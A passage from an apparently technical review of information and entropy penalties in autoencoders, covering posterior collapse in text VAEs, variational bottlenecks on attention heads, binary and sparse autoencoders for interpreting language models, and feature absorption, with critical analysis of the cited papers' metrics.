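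The discrete tags are the easiest version for people to read, but the parser scores 12 points lower with them than with the continuous code. Some of that loss comes from allowing only 64 tags, but the better parser clearly used distinctions that a short list of named categories leaves out.

### Why a text autoencoder ignores its code

The parser had to use the codes because it had no other information about the sentence. The decoder in a text autoencoder usually has another source of information, so the same penalty can leave the code carrying no information.

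Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, wanted one vector to represent a whole sentence, including its topic and style. They built a variational autoencoder. Its recurrent encoder reads the sentence and outputs a Gaussian, and the network samples a vector from it. A recurrent decoder then reproduces the sentence word by word, using the vector and the correct previous words at each step.

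In almost all of their first runs, the KL penalty went to zero. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution (the posterior) becomes identical to the reference distribution (the prior). It happens in four steps:

1. Early in training, the code is mostly noise to the decoder, but the previous words are useful at once. The decoder learns to predict from the words and to ignore the code.
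2. Changing the code then hardly changes the predictions, so the encoder gets almost no gradient from the reconstruction loss.
3. The KL penalty still has a gradient. It pulls every sentence's mean toward 0 and its variance toward 1.
4. Once all sentences have the same distribution, the code is pure noise, and the decoder has no reason to start using it.

Better optimization alone wouldn't solve the problem, because ignoring the code can give the lowest loss. Suppose each sentence consists of ten random words from the eight-word example, either all animals or all tools. The encoder could represent the category with means of +1 and −1 and a σ of 0.5, which adds 0.82 nats to the loss. If the decoder sees the previous words, the category is unknown only at the first word, so the code reduces the prediction loss by 0.63 nats there and by nothing afterwards. Using the code therefore raises the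 total loss by 0.19 nats.

If the decoder isn't given the previous words, it has to infer the category again at every word. The same code then reduces the decoder's loss by 6.3 nats, for the same penalty of 0.82. In general, the total loss can't fall below the entropy of the sentences, and a decoder that models sentences perfectly reaches that minimum without any code.

Bowman and colleagues' results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, follow this pattern. The losses are in nats per sentence on test data.

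| Decoder | Language model without a code | Autoencoder, total | KL part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Doesn't see previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The autoencoder's totals are upper bounds and the language model's are exact, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the autoencoder. With the normal decoder, the code contained at most 2 nats, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely kinds of sentence. Without the remedies described below, the KL was reliably zero and the model performed like an ordinary language model.

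This collapse is harder to notice than the one Yu saw with a fixed penalty weight, where predictions got worse. An autoencoder with an empty code can still have an excellent loss, so researchers have to check the KL value separately.

### Remedies for the empty code

As one remedy, Bowman and colleagues started the KL weight at zero and gradually raised it to 1, a method now called KL annealing. This lets the encoder store information in the code while the penalty is still small. In a typical run, the KL rose sharply at first, dropped when the penalty took effect, and slowly rose again as the model learned to use the code more efficiently. Annealing doesn't change the final objective, so it doesn't help where an empty code is the best solution.

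The other remedy was word dropout, which randomly replaces some of the previous words with a placeholder for an unknown word, so that the decoder must rely more on the code. As Bowman and colleagues removed more words, the code contained more information, but the total loss got worse. With all words removed, the decoder produced phrases like "the in in of the".

Later work in the 2010s combined a gradually increasing KL weight with word removal. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) raised the weight over the first 20,000 of a million training steps and removed 30% of the words for its recurrent baseline. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found both techniques very useful, but models that reproduced sentences more accurately tended to have gaps between their codes, so a randomly chosen code gave a worse sentence. With a constant KL weight of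 0.001, the model behaved much like an ordinary autoencoder without noise.

A third remedy, called free bits, guarantees a minimum KL for each dimension. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the formula as

sum over dimensions of max(KL of the dimension, λ)

With 32 dimensions and λ = 0.1, the encoder can use up to 3.2 nats without penalty if it spreads them evenly. This removes the incentive to empty the code completely, but a dimension can reach the minimum KL without carrying any information about the sentence. For example, if the encoder gives every sentence a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 1 in some dimension, the KL there is 0.1 nats.

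Recent systems often weaken the penalty or avoid it. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) used a variational autoencoder built on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with a KL weight of only 0.01, and stored the means without noise as its codes. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly raising and lowering the weight made training unstable in Optimus, an earlier transformer-based autoencoder. The paper's own model picks codes from a fixed-size codebook, which makes the KL term constant, so the term can't cause the code to collapse or push the model to discard information.

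When the code contained information, it was mostly about the sentence's form. Bowman and colleagues decoded points along the straight line between two sentences' codes. The decoded sentences were grammatical, whereas those from an ordinary autoencoder generally were not. Neighboring sentences had similar lengths and sequences of parts of speech, and some shared a topic. But sentences with different meanings, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could also have similar codes. The penalty made the space of codes smoother. This doesn't imply that each dimension had a meaning, and Bowman and colleagues didn't test single dimensions.

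### Bottlenecks on attention heads

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) uses variational bottlenecks specifically to make a transformer easier to understand. The model is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Patches exchange information only through attention heads. Murphy put a separate bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 heads, before the model adds that output to a patch's hidden state. The penalty therefore limits the information passed between patches but not the rest of each patch's hidden state.

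Murphy trained the models from scratch to classify images from 100 categories. A model without attention classified 69.2% of images correctly, and an unmodified model 78.2%. Accuracy rose smoothly between these values as the heads sent more information. Sending about one nat for every ten patches added one to two percentage points, and sending one nat per patch added roughly another two. Even without a penalty (β = 0), the bottlenecks lowered accuracy by about a percentage point.

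At strong compression, most heads collapsed to the reference distribution:

| β | Active heads, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

This is the same posterior collapse as in text autoencoders, but here it is useful. A collapsed head outputs noise that does not depend on the image, so anyone studying the model can ignore that head. The heads that remained active often used only one or two dimensions, which made their messages easy to plot.

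The only active head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 random patches and pasted copies of each into other parts of its image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. A head from the β = 4 model that didn't seem to detect repetition showed no such trend. For all three random seeds, the β = 10 model had a head that appeared to respond to repetition, and the messages from these heads were very similar.

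This is better evidence than a visual impression of clusters, since Murphy predicted how the head would respond and then changed the input to check. It shows what activates the head, but not how the message affects the classification. Without the same test on an unmodified model, we also can't tell whether the penalty created a clear repetition detector or only suppressed the heads around an existing one. The approach also gets harder to apply as the model gets better. Murphy notes that heads diversify as the penalty weakens, and that a wide gap remains between the models with few active heads and those that approach normal accuracy.

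### Recent work on language models

In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) put a variational bottleneck between the lower and upper layers of a language model. They trained a network to predict each token's code from the earlier codes, and used its prediction as the reference distribution instead of a fixed one. The KL penalty therefore counts only information that the earlier codes didn't predict.

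They added such a bottleneck to Llama 3.2 3B, keeping the model's own weights fixed. In the early layers, the KL was very low and the next-token loss rose significantly, most likely because of posterior collapse. Here the collapse affected the predictions because the upper layers had no other access to the text. The bottleneck did little harm when placed after layers 18 to 24.

Herrmann and colleagues used the KL to measure how much new computation a text requires. In a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the KL was low for memorized sequences and random tokens, and high when the model had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language from examples. Llama's correct solutions to math problems tended to have a higher KL than its incorrect ones, so a strong penalty could remove information that the model needs to solve problems correctly. However, repeating a random sequence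 also raised the KL, so a high value can simply reflect copying. The experiments measure how much information the codes contain and don't test what any dimension represents.

*VIB-Probe* (2026) applies a variational bottleneck to the outputs of attention heads in models that process images and text. It is closer to Murphy's work in which part of the model it analyzes, but it is used to detect hallucinations rather than to find concepts.

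The closest language-model counterpart that tests interpretability is *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025). It studies sparse autoencoders that add noise and a KL penalty to the feature activations, in the hope that limited capacity will push them toward more general features. But public implementations fix the variance at 1 and never add the noise. The Gaussian KL penalty then reduces to ½μ² per feature, which only penalizes large activations and doesn't limit information.

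Baker and Li's autoencoder represented the hidden states of a one-layer language model using the 256 most active of 2,048 features. Without noise, it reproduced 90% of the hidden states' variance. With noise, it reproduced 35% with no KL penalty and 33% at the smallest nonzero KL weight. The noise caused nearly all of this drop because it changed which features were in the top 256. Two passes over the same token selected sets that overlapped only slightly more than random ones.

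Baker and Li tested interpretability on another model, Pythia-70M, using the version without noise. Only 1,474 of the variational autoencoder's 8,192 features were live, so they compared it with an ordinary autoencoder cut down to the same number. On a metric of how well removing a few features corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, the variational version scored 0.10 against 0.02. On a metric of whether removing features affects one class without disturbing the rest, it scored 0.11 against 0.19. The comparison covers a single pair of autoencoders, which also differed in how training revived dead features. Baker and Li point out that reporting only one metric would have supported a confident claim for or against the variational version, depending on the metric.

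## A binary autoencoder trained with an entropy penalty

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), Cho and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to rewrite its hidden states as strings of zeros and ones, with a penalty on the entropy of those strings. This penalty can limit information, whereas the KL penalty in the autoencoder that Baker and Li tested for interpretability didn't. At most layers, the binary autoencoder produced more features with some interpretability than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. But its average feature was less interpretable than with the strongest alternative, and the experiments don't show how much the entropy penalty contributed.

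### From hidden state to binary code

In Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller of the two models studied, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The code has four times as many units, 8,192. The autoencoder works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, which gives one number per unit.
2. A step function turns each negative number into 0 and every other number into 1. The resulting string is the code Z.
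3. To reconstruct the hidden state, the autoencoder adds up the vectors of all units that are on, plus a constant vector.

Each unit's vector is a feature. A unit that is on always adds its vector at full strength, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder can vary how much of a feature it adds.

Like hard binning, a step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could never adjust the first matrix. Cho and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. They compute the code with the step function, but compute gradients as if the step function were a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The sigmoid's slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 at x = 0 and less than 0.01 at x = 5, so units close to switching change the most.

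Training minimizes

reconstruction error + α_e × (sum of unit entropies) + α_c × (sum of absolute covariances)

The reconstruction error is the average distance between a hidden state and its reconstruction. To get the unit entropies, the algorithm computes the share p of a batch of 512 hidden states for which each unit is on. The entropy of such a unit is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A unit's entropy is 1 bit if it is on for half the inputs, 0.08 bits if it is on for 1% of them, and zero if it never changes. The penalty therefore depends on how often each unit is on across inputs, whereas most sparse autoencoders limit how many units are active on each input.

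As in Barlow's work, the sum of the unit entropies exceeds the joint entropy H(Z) unless the units are independent. The covariance penalty discourages pairs of units from varying together and so brings the sum closer to H(Z). It can't guarantee that the two are equal, because it measures only pairwise covariance. Suppose two units are independent coin flips and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair has zero covariance, but the sum is 3 bits and H(Z) is 2 bits.

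The encoder adds no noise, so I(X;Z) equals H(Z), and the penalty lowers an upper bound on the information the code contains about the hidden state. Theory and training match more closely here than in Yu's experiments.

### A missing term

The formula printed in the paper is only −Σ p log₂ p, without the term for the inputs on which the unit is off. A short Japanese version by the same team, 趙, 楊 and colleagues (2026), in *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ*, has the same formula. The difference matters most for units that are usually on:

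| Share of inputs with the unit on | Full entropy (bits) | Printed formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A unit that is on 99% of the time carries as much information as one that is on 1% of the time, but the printed formula penalizes it only about a fifth as much. The penalty is largest for a unit that is on 37% of the time, so it pushes any unit that is on more often than that toward being on all the time.

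Training could exploit this without reducing accuracy. Suppose a unit is on for the 1% of tokens that concern animals. Reversing the signs of its incoming weights turns it on for the other 99%. If training also reverses the unit's vector and adds the original vector to the constant, the reconstructions and the covariance penalty stay the same, but the entropy term falls. The printed formula would therefore reward dense features, meaning features active on a large share of inputs, although Cho and colleagues designed the method to prevent them.

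They probably used the full formula in practice, because each fair coin flip in the synthetic test described next came out at about 1 bit. The printed formula would give half a bit for a unit that copies the coin. The printed surrogate gradient also leaves out the sigmoid, so a second misprint wouldn't be surprising. The code, which they promised to release once the paper is accepted, would show which formula they used.

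### Counting coin flips

To check the entropy estimates, Cho and colleagues made artificial data with a known entropy. They chose r perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. For each data point, they flipped a fair coin for every direction and added up the directions whose coins came up heads, so the data have an entropy of r bits. They made 65,536 points for each of several values of r up to 512.

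With the penalties on, the estimated entropy closely tracked r, even when the code had up to 16 times as many units as the input had dimensions. Without either penalty, the estimates were clearly too high, though still fairly close to r. This is good evidence that the penalties remove redundant activity that the reconstruction error alone would allow.

The test is easy in one respect, because the data consist of independent on/off directions, which this autoencoder can represent. The empirical distribution over 65,536 points has an entropy of at most 16 bits, but the estimate adds up the entropies of individual units and can reach 512 bits. This is correct here because the sum assumes independence and the coin flips are independent. Nobody knows whether the units in a code for Llama's hidden states are independent too.

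Cho and colleagues also applied the estimator to Llama 3.2 1B, using 262,144 texts and training a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then leveled off. The plateau was higher in deeper layers but always below 700 bits. They interpret it as a limit on how much information about the text a layer can hold.

When the language model had to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the estimated entropy of its last hidden state fell as the number of solved examples in the prompt increased. The researchers conclude that the model learns from examples in a prompt by removing information irrelevant to the task. This is possible, but the estimates are upper bounds on the entropy of codes that don't fully reconstruct the hidden states. A lower estimate might therefore mean only that the autoencoder left out more of the detail.

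### How the features were scored

Every unit that is on has the same value, so the values alone don't show which features matter most on a given token. For the interpretability test, Cho and colleagues rank units by "burstiness", the logarithm of the difference between a unit's value and its average value. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order.

趙 and colleagues give an example with four units whose averages are 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If their values on some token are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the absolute differences from the averages are 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4. The first unit ranks highest because it is on but is usually off. The third ranks second because it is off but is usually on, so a feature can count as active on a token because its unit is off.

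The ten highest-ranked units count as active on each token. The scoring method, called ComSem, then has three steps:

1. Collect the tokens on which a feature counts as active, from a sample of 8,192 tokens of fiction.
2. Show a language model five of these tokens in their sentences and ask for a short phrase that says what they have in common.
3. Show the language model up to eight other tokens on which the feature is active and ask whether the phrase fits each one. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

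This avoids asking a language model to predict long lists of numbers, which Cho and colleagues consider unreliable. Some of the resulting descriptions are specific, such as "body part nouns" and "verbs of visual attention or perception".

The judge sees only tokens on which the feature is active, so the score measures precision and not recall. If a feature responds to one noun in fifty, the description "nouns" still gets a perfect score. The instructions forbid very general descriptions such as "words", which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The sample is also so small that a concept found in one token out of 10,000 would appear about once, too rarely to get a score.

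Cho and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its score is above zero, which takes only one "yes" in eight tries. A description that fits a random token 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting at least one. The number of features with a nonzero score is therefore a weak measure of how many clear concepts an autoencoder has found.

### More features, lower scores

The strongest competitor was a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations on each input (here, k = 15). The table shows the results when GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the descriptions. Layer 20 is from Llama 3.2 3B, and the other layers are from the 1B model.

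| Layer | Autoencoder | Active features | Score above zero | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Top-k | 3,531 | 2,614 | 0.439 |
| 5 | Binary | 3,012 | 2,249 | 0.422 |
| 9 | Top-k | 3,179 | 2,389 | 0.450 |
| 9 | Binary | 4,675 | 3,370 | 0.370 |
| 11 | Top-k | 3,417 | 2,540 | 0.440 |
| 11 | Binary | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 14 | Top-k | 2,702 | 1,900 | 0.389 |
| 14 | Binary | 6,120 | 3,963 | 0.324 |
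| 20 | Top-k | 3,234 | 2,286 | 0.402 |
| 20 | Binary | 9,308 | 5,956 | 0.308 |

At layer 5, the top-k autoencoder did better on all three measures. At the other layers, the binary autoencoder had more active features and more features with a nonzero score, but a lower mean score.

Both can be true because adding mediocre features increases the count and lowers the average. At layer 11, if 3,417 of the binary autoencoder's features were as good as the average top-k feature, its other 2,047 features would have a mean score of 0.23. Someone who wants to catalog as many concepts as possible might still prefer the binary autoencoder, but top-k would be better for trusting the description of a feature picked at random.

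The comparisons with the other methods are less informative. One method used a fixed activation threshold of 0.5, and its number of active features rose from 17 at layer 5 to 2,948 at layer 14. This suggests that the threshold suited some layers much better than others.

### Are the extra features just harder to describe?

Cho and colleagues argue that the binary autoencoder's average is lower because it also finds features that are hard to put into words. One unit responded to the letters "em" in "trembled" and in "lem me". GPT described it as related to trembling or shaking, and the description scored zero. A person could have described this unit correctly. The instructions to GPT also forbade describing tokens as word fragments, which makes some units harder to describe correctly.

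So the explanation is right for some features, but a few chosen examples can't show how many. The top-k autoencoder may also have features like this, and Cho and colleagues don't compare the low-scoring features of the two autoencoders.

They also plotted the hidden states that activate three high-scoring and three low-scoring features. The states for the high-scoring features formed clusters, while those for the low-scoring features were scattered. They interpret the scatter as a sign that the low-scoring features reflect finer structure, which would take a better autoencoder to find. But a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, would also produce a scattered plot.

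In a further comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, they removed low-scoring features from the binary autoencoder only. At layer 11, its best 3,500 features had a mean score of 0.574, compared with 0.452 for the unfiltered top-k autoencoder. A fairer comparison, using the published numbers, also filters the top-k autoencoder. Removing only its zero-scoring features leaves 2,684 features with a mean of 0.575.

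At this layer, the binary autoencoder therefore yields about 30% more features at the same average score. Its advantage is larger in the 3B model, with 5,700 features averaging 0.544 against 2,508 averaging 0.548. At layer 14, its best 3,970 features averaged only 0.496, compared with 0.564 for the 2,004 top-k features that scored above zero. All of these filtered averages are somewhat too high because the same eight or fewer answers are used both to select the features and to score them. Testing the selected features on new tokens would correct this.

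Some of the additional features may also be pieces of a single concept. An on/off unit can't represent a graded property such as the brightness of a color, so the autoencoder has to split it across several units. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is why the number of active binary features doubles between layers 5 and 14 while the number of top-k features doesn't grow. If they are right, a larger count partly reflects this splitting and doesn't mean that the autoencoder found more concepts.

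### What the entropy penalty contributed

The binary autoencoder differs from the top-k autoencoder in at least its step function, its penalties, and its rule for ranking features. Isolating the effect of the entropy penalty would require training the binary autoencoder on the same hidden states without that penalty and scoring the features in the same way. Cho and colleagues turned the penalties off only for the synthetic data. The 2026 revision of the paper adds a steering test, which intervenes on the language model through its features, and a variant with more than one bit per unit, but neither isolates the penalty's effect. We therefore can't say whether lower entropy made the features more or less interpretable, or made no difference.

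The ranking rule alone can greatly change the number of active features. When Cho and colleagues rescaled the activations of an ordinary sparse autoencoder to give every unit the same mean and spread, the number rose from 1,914 to 3,161 at layer 9 but fell from 1,922 to 567 at layer 5. They didn't try this with the top-k autoencoder.

The rule also makes dense features less visible. A unit that is on for 70% of tokens differs from its average by only 0.3 when it is on, so it will rarely be in the top ten on those tokens. Cho and colleagues show that their features are active much less often than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and attribute this to the entropy penalty. If they counted activity after the ranking, the ranking could have removed dense units from the results even without the penalty.

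The penalty seems to have some effect on real hidden states. As a possible application, Cho and colleagues compressed about 16.7 gigabytes of these states by storing only the units that differ from their usual value. They used both the default penalty weights of 10⁻⁷ and weights 100 times smaller.

| Layer | Stored size, default | Stored size, weaker penalties | Cosine with original, default | Cosine with original, weaker penalties |
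|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 141 MB | 170 MB | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 173 MB | 183 MB | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 166 MB | 206 MB | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 178 MB | 270 MB | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The stored sizes include the autoencoder, so the codes alone grew by a larger percentage than the totals. Stronger penalties thus gave shorter codes, but the directions of the reconstructions matched those of the original hidden states less closely. The mean squared error was higher with stronger penalties at two layers and lower at the other two.

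Even the best of these reconstructions, with a cosine of 0.86, leaves about a quarter of a vector's squared length unexplained however one rescales it, and the worst, at 0.68, leaves more than half. The code didn't collapse, since thousands of its units remained in use, but the lost part of the hidden states could contain concepts that the feature scores can't detect. Scoring the features of the autoencoders with weaker penalties would have been a simple way to see whether the penalties affect interpretability.

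### Binary codes without an entropy penalty

The closest outside evidence is from *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). They used a step function without an entropy penalty, and controlled sparsity by keeping only the k largest activations on each input and setting them to 1. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Their interpretability results are for SmolLM2-135M, the smaller of the two language models they studied.

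On fuzzing, which tests whether a feature's description picks out the right tokens, the binary transcoders scored as well as continuous ones or better at every layer and every k tested. So a step function can improve this kind of score without an entropy penalty.

The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. The binary versions had more extremely dense features, which were hard to interpret. At layer 9, one binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%.

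A few such features can make a large difference. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have a score of 0.9, and one is active on 50% and has a score of 0.3. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by activity is 0.40. Most of the feature activity in a text would come from the one with a poor description.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that when every activation has to be 0 or 1, these dense features take on information that a continuous code would store in weak activations. Binary transcoders also raised the language model's next-token loss more than continuous ones did when they replaced the original block. But classifiers limited to a few features identified labeled concepts better with the binary version at three of four layers, scoring 66.9 against 60.3 at layer 9.

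An entropy penalty might help with the dense features in particular, because the full formula penalizes a unit that is on half the time about twelve times as much as one that is on 1% of the time. That would fit Cho and colleagues' claim that their method suppresses dense features. But the two studies differ in language model, type of autoencoder, scoring and ranking, so comparing them can't replace an experiment that changes only the penalty.

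Setting the penalty to zero wouldn't be a fair control either, because nothing else in the autoencoder of Cho and colleagues limits how many units are on, and the code could become dense for that reason alone. A better control would limit the number of active units as Quirke and colleagues do, and match the penalized autoencoder in reconstruction error and average number of active units. Researchers would then rank and score the features of both autoencoders in the same way, and report plain and activity-weighted averages. If the control also had more than 5,000 active features at layer 11 with similar scores, the entropy penalty would not be the reason for the binary autoencoder's larger count.

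## Sparse autoencoders and what a shorter code does to concepts

Many researchers use ordinary sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models. These autoencoders penalize how many features are active on each input, or how strongly, and have no entropy term. Results with them are still relevant to entropy penalties, because a sparser code is usually a shorter one. Sparsity helps produce features that people can name, but it also favors features that are inactive on some of the cases their names cover. A simple calculation suggests that an entropy penalty on single units would also favor such features.

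### The loss, and how it relates to code length

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a finished language model. From a hidden state x, it computes the activations f of its features, usually many more than x has dimensions, and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most activations can be exactly zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimizes

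‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The second term is the L1 penalty. It is used in place of L0 (the number of nonzero activations) because L0 has no useful gradient. Because the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that stay nonzero, many newer autoencoders set L0 directly. Top-k autoencoders set it for every input, while BatchTopK autoencoders set only its average over a batch.

To see how sparsity relates to code length, imagine sending someone a hidden state as a list of its active features. With D features in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ D bits, and giving its strength takes another B bits. The list is then at most about

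L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

long. This formula is from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. For a fixed dictionary and precision, halving L0 halves the list.

L0 still differs from entropy because it ignores how often each feature is active. If each of the eight words in the earlier example has its own feature, L0 is 1 and H(Z) is 3 bits. If every word activates the same feature at the same strength, L0 is also 1, but H(Z) is zero. A code with a low L0 can also carry a lot of information. There are about 2⁴⁸⁶ ways to choose 50 active features out of 16,384, so the choice alone can carry up to about 486 bits.

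### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Minimizing L0 alone favors ever larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, every hidden state has its own feature, and the dictionary lists examples, not concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description length among those that reconstruct equally well. This penalizes larger dictionaries, because naming each feature takes more bits.

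They illustrate this with GPT-2, using 7 bits per number:

| Code for one hidden state | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw hidden state | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying two terms that the paper's formula adds. With the correct figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it reconstructs only 93% of the variance.

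The 2,006 bits assume that all texts are equally likely. At a next-token loss of 3.3 nats, about the ordinary model's loss in Yu's experiment, 128 tokens contain only about 610 bits, so giving common texts shorter names could make the last code the shortest. Using the features' frequencies would also shorten the autoencoder's code, by an unknown amount. The better objection to one feature per text is the size of the dictionary, which the receiver also needs. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore its size because it doesn't grow with the amount of data, but a dictionary with an entry for every possible text is enormous.

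Their experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of language. It had five steps:

1. Choose an acceptable reconstruction error.
2. Train autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and values of L0 that all reach it.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as possible without noticeably raising the error. About 5 bits per nonzero activation were enough.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded activations, and add up the entropies.
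5. Choose the autoencoder with the smallest sum.

Small dictionaries with many active features learned fragments of digits, while large dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the smallest sum learned pen strokes that many digits share.

This is encouraging, since choosing by a sum of entropies gave the parts that a person might choose. But Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye, and they used the entropy only to choose among autoencoders they had already trained. They left adding the entropy to the loss for future work, and Cho and colleagues later took roughly that step with their binary autoencoder.

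Description length can also be a better guide than sparsity when two concepts are independent. Suppose 10% of inputs are red, 10% are triangles, and 1% are both. An autoencoder can have one feature for "red" and one for "triangle", or it can add a third for "red triangle" and turn off the other two on those inputs. The third feature lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favors it. But it raises the sum of the features' entropies from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so an entropy penalty favors keeping the two concepts separate.

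If half of the red inputs are triangles, the third feature lowers L0 to 0.15 and the description length to 0.859 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a combined feature always lowers L0 but shortens the description only if the two concepts are correlated strongly enough.

### Feature absorption

When one concept is a special case of another, however, the general feature often fails to activate where the more specific feature already implies it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this effect and calls it feature absorption.

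Their main example is an autoencoder with 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most tokens that start with "s", but not on "short". Another is active on variants of the word "short". This second feature's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with s" direction as the first feature's does, but the second feature is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with s" to the reconstruction.

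To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed only the rest of that feature and left its "starts with s" component in place, the effect was no longer significant.

First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. To measure absorption, the researchers proceeded as follows for each letter:

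1. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to recognize tokens that start with the letter.
2. They found the feature, or small group of features, that did this best.
3. They collected the tokens that the classifier got right but on which all of those features were silent.
4. On each of these tokens, they estimated how much every feature contributed to the model's ability to name the letter. They counted an absorption if one feature contributed far more than any other and its direction had a small positive cosine with the classifier's.

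The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the classifier gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher for larger dictionaries and lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 features, 40 of them active on average. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is only weakly active.

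Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 features had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both the general and the specific concept, p₁₀ the share with only the general one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average L1 penalty from the two features is proportional to

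p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. Training therefore pushes toward full absorption. The proof assumes that the two directions are perpendicular and always have the same strength. In simulations where the strength varied, or where the specific concept sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature was often weakly active instead of silent.

A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect and eliminate the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the term absorption for this effect as well in *HiPACE*. In their model, each specific concept adds the general direction plus a direction of its own with length α. If k specific concepts are active, encoding all of them separately adds λk to the loss, while encoding only the general direction adds λ plus an error of α²k. The general feature alone gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2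 for k = 2 and α = 1. No such threshold exists if only one specific concept is active at a time, so the result applies only to inputs that combine several related concepts.

### An entropy penalty rewards the same gap

The following is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose 10% of tokens start with "s", and the word "short" makes up 1% of all tokens. An autoencoder has one on/off unit for "starts with s" and another for "short". The first unit can be on for every token that starts with "s", or for all of them except "short". In the second case, the direction of the "short" unit has to include the "starts with s" direction to keep the reconstruction the same.

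| Quantity | On for every case | Off for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active units | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of the "starts with s" unit (bits) | 0.469 | 0.436 |
| Entropy of the "short" unit (bits) | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sum of the unit entropies (bits) | 0.550 | 0.517 |
| Joint entropy (bits) | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Covariance of the units | 0.009 | −0.0009 |

Both codes distinguish the same three cases (another letter, "short", and any other word with "s"), so their joint entropy is the same, and a penalty on H(Z) would be the same for both. But the code with a gap in the concept has a lower sum of unit entropies and a covariance ten times closer to zero, so a penalty on either quantity favors it.

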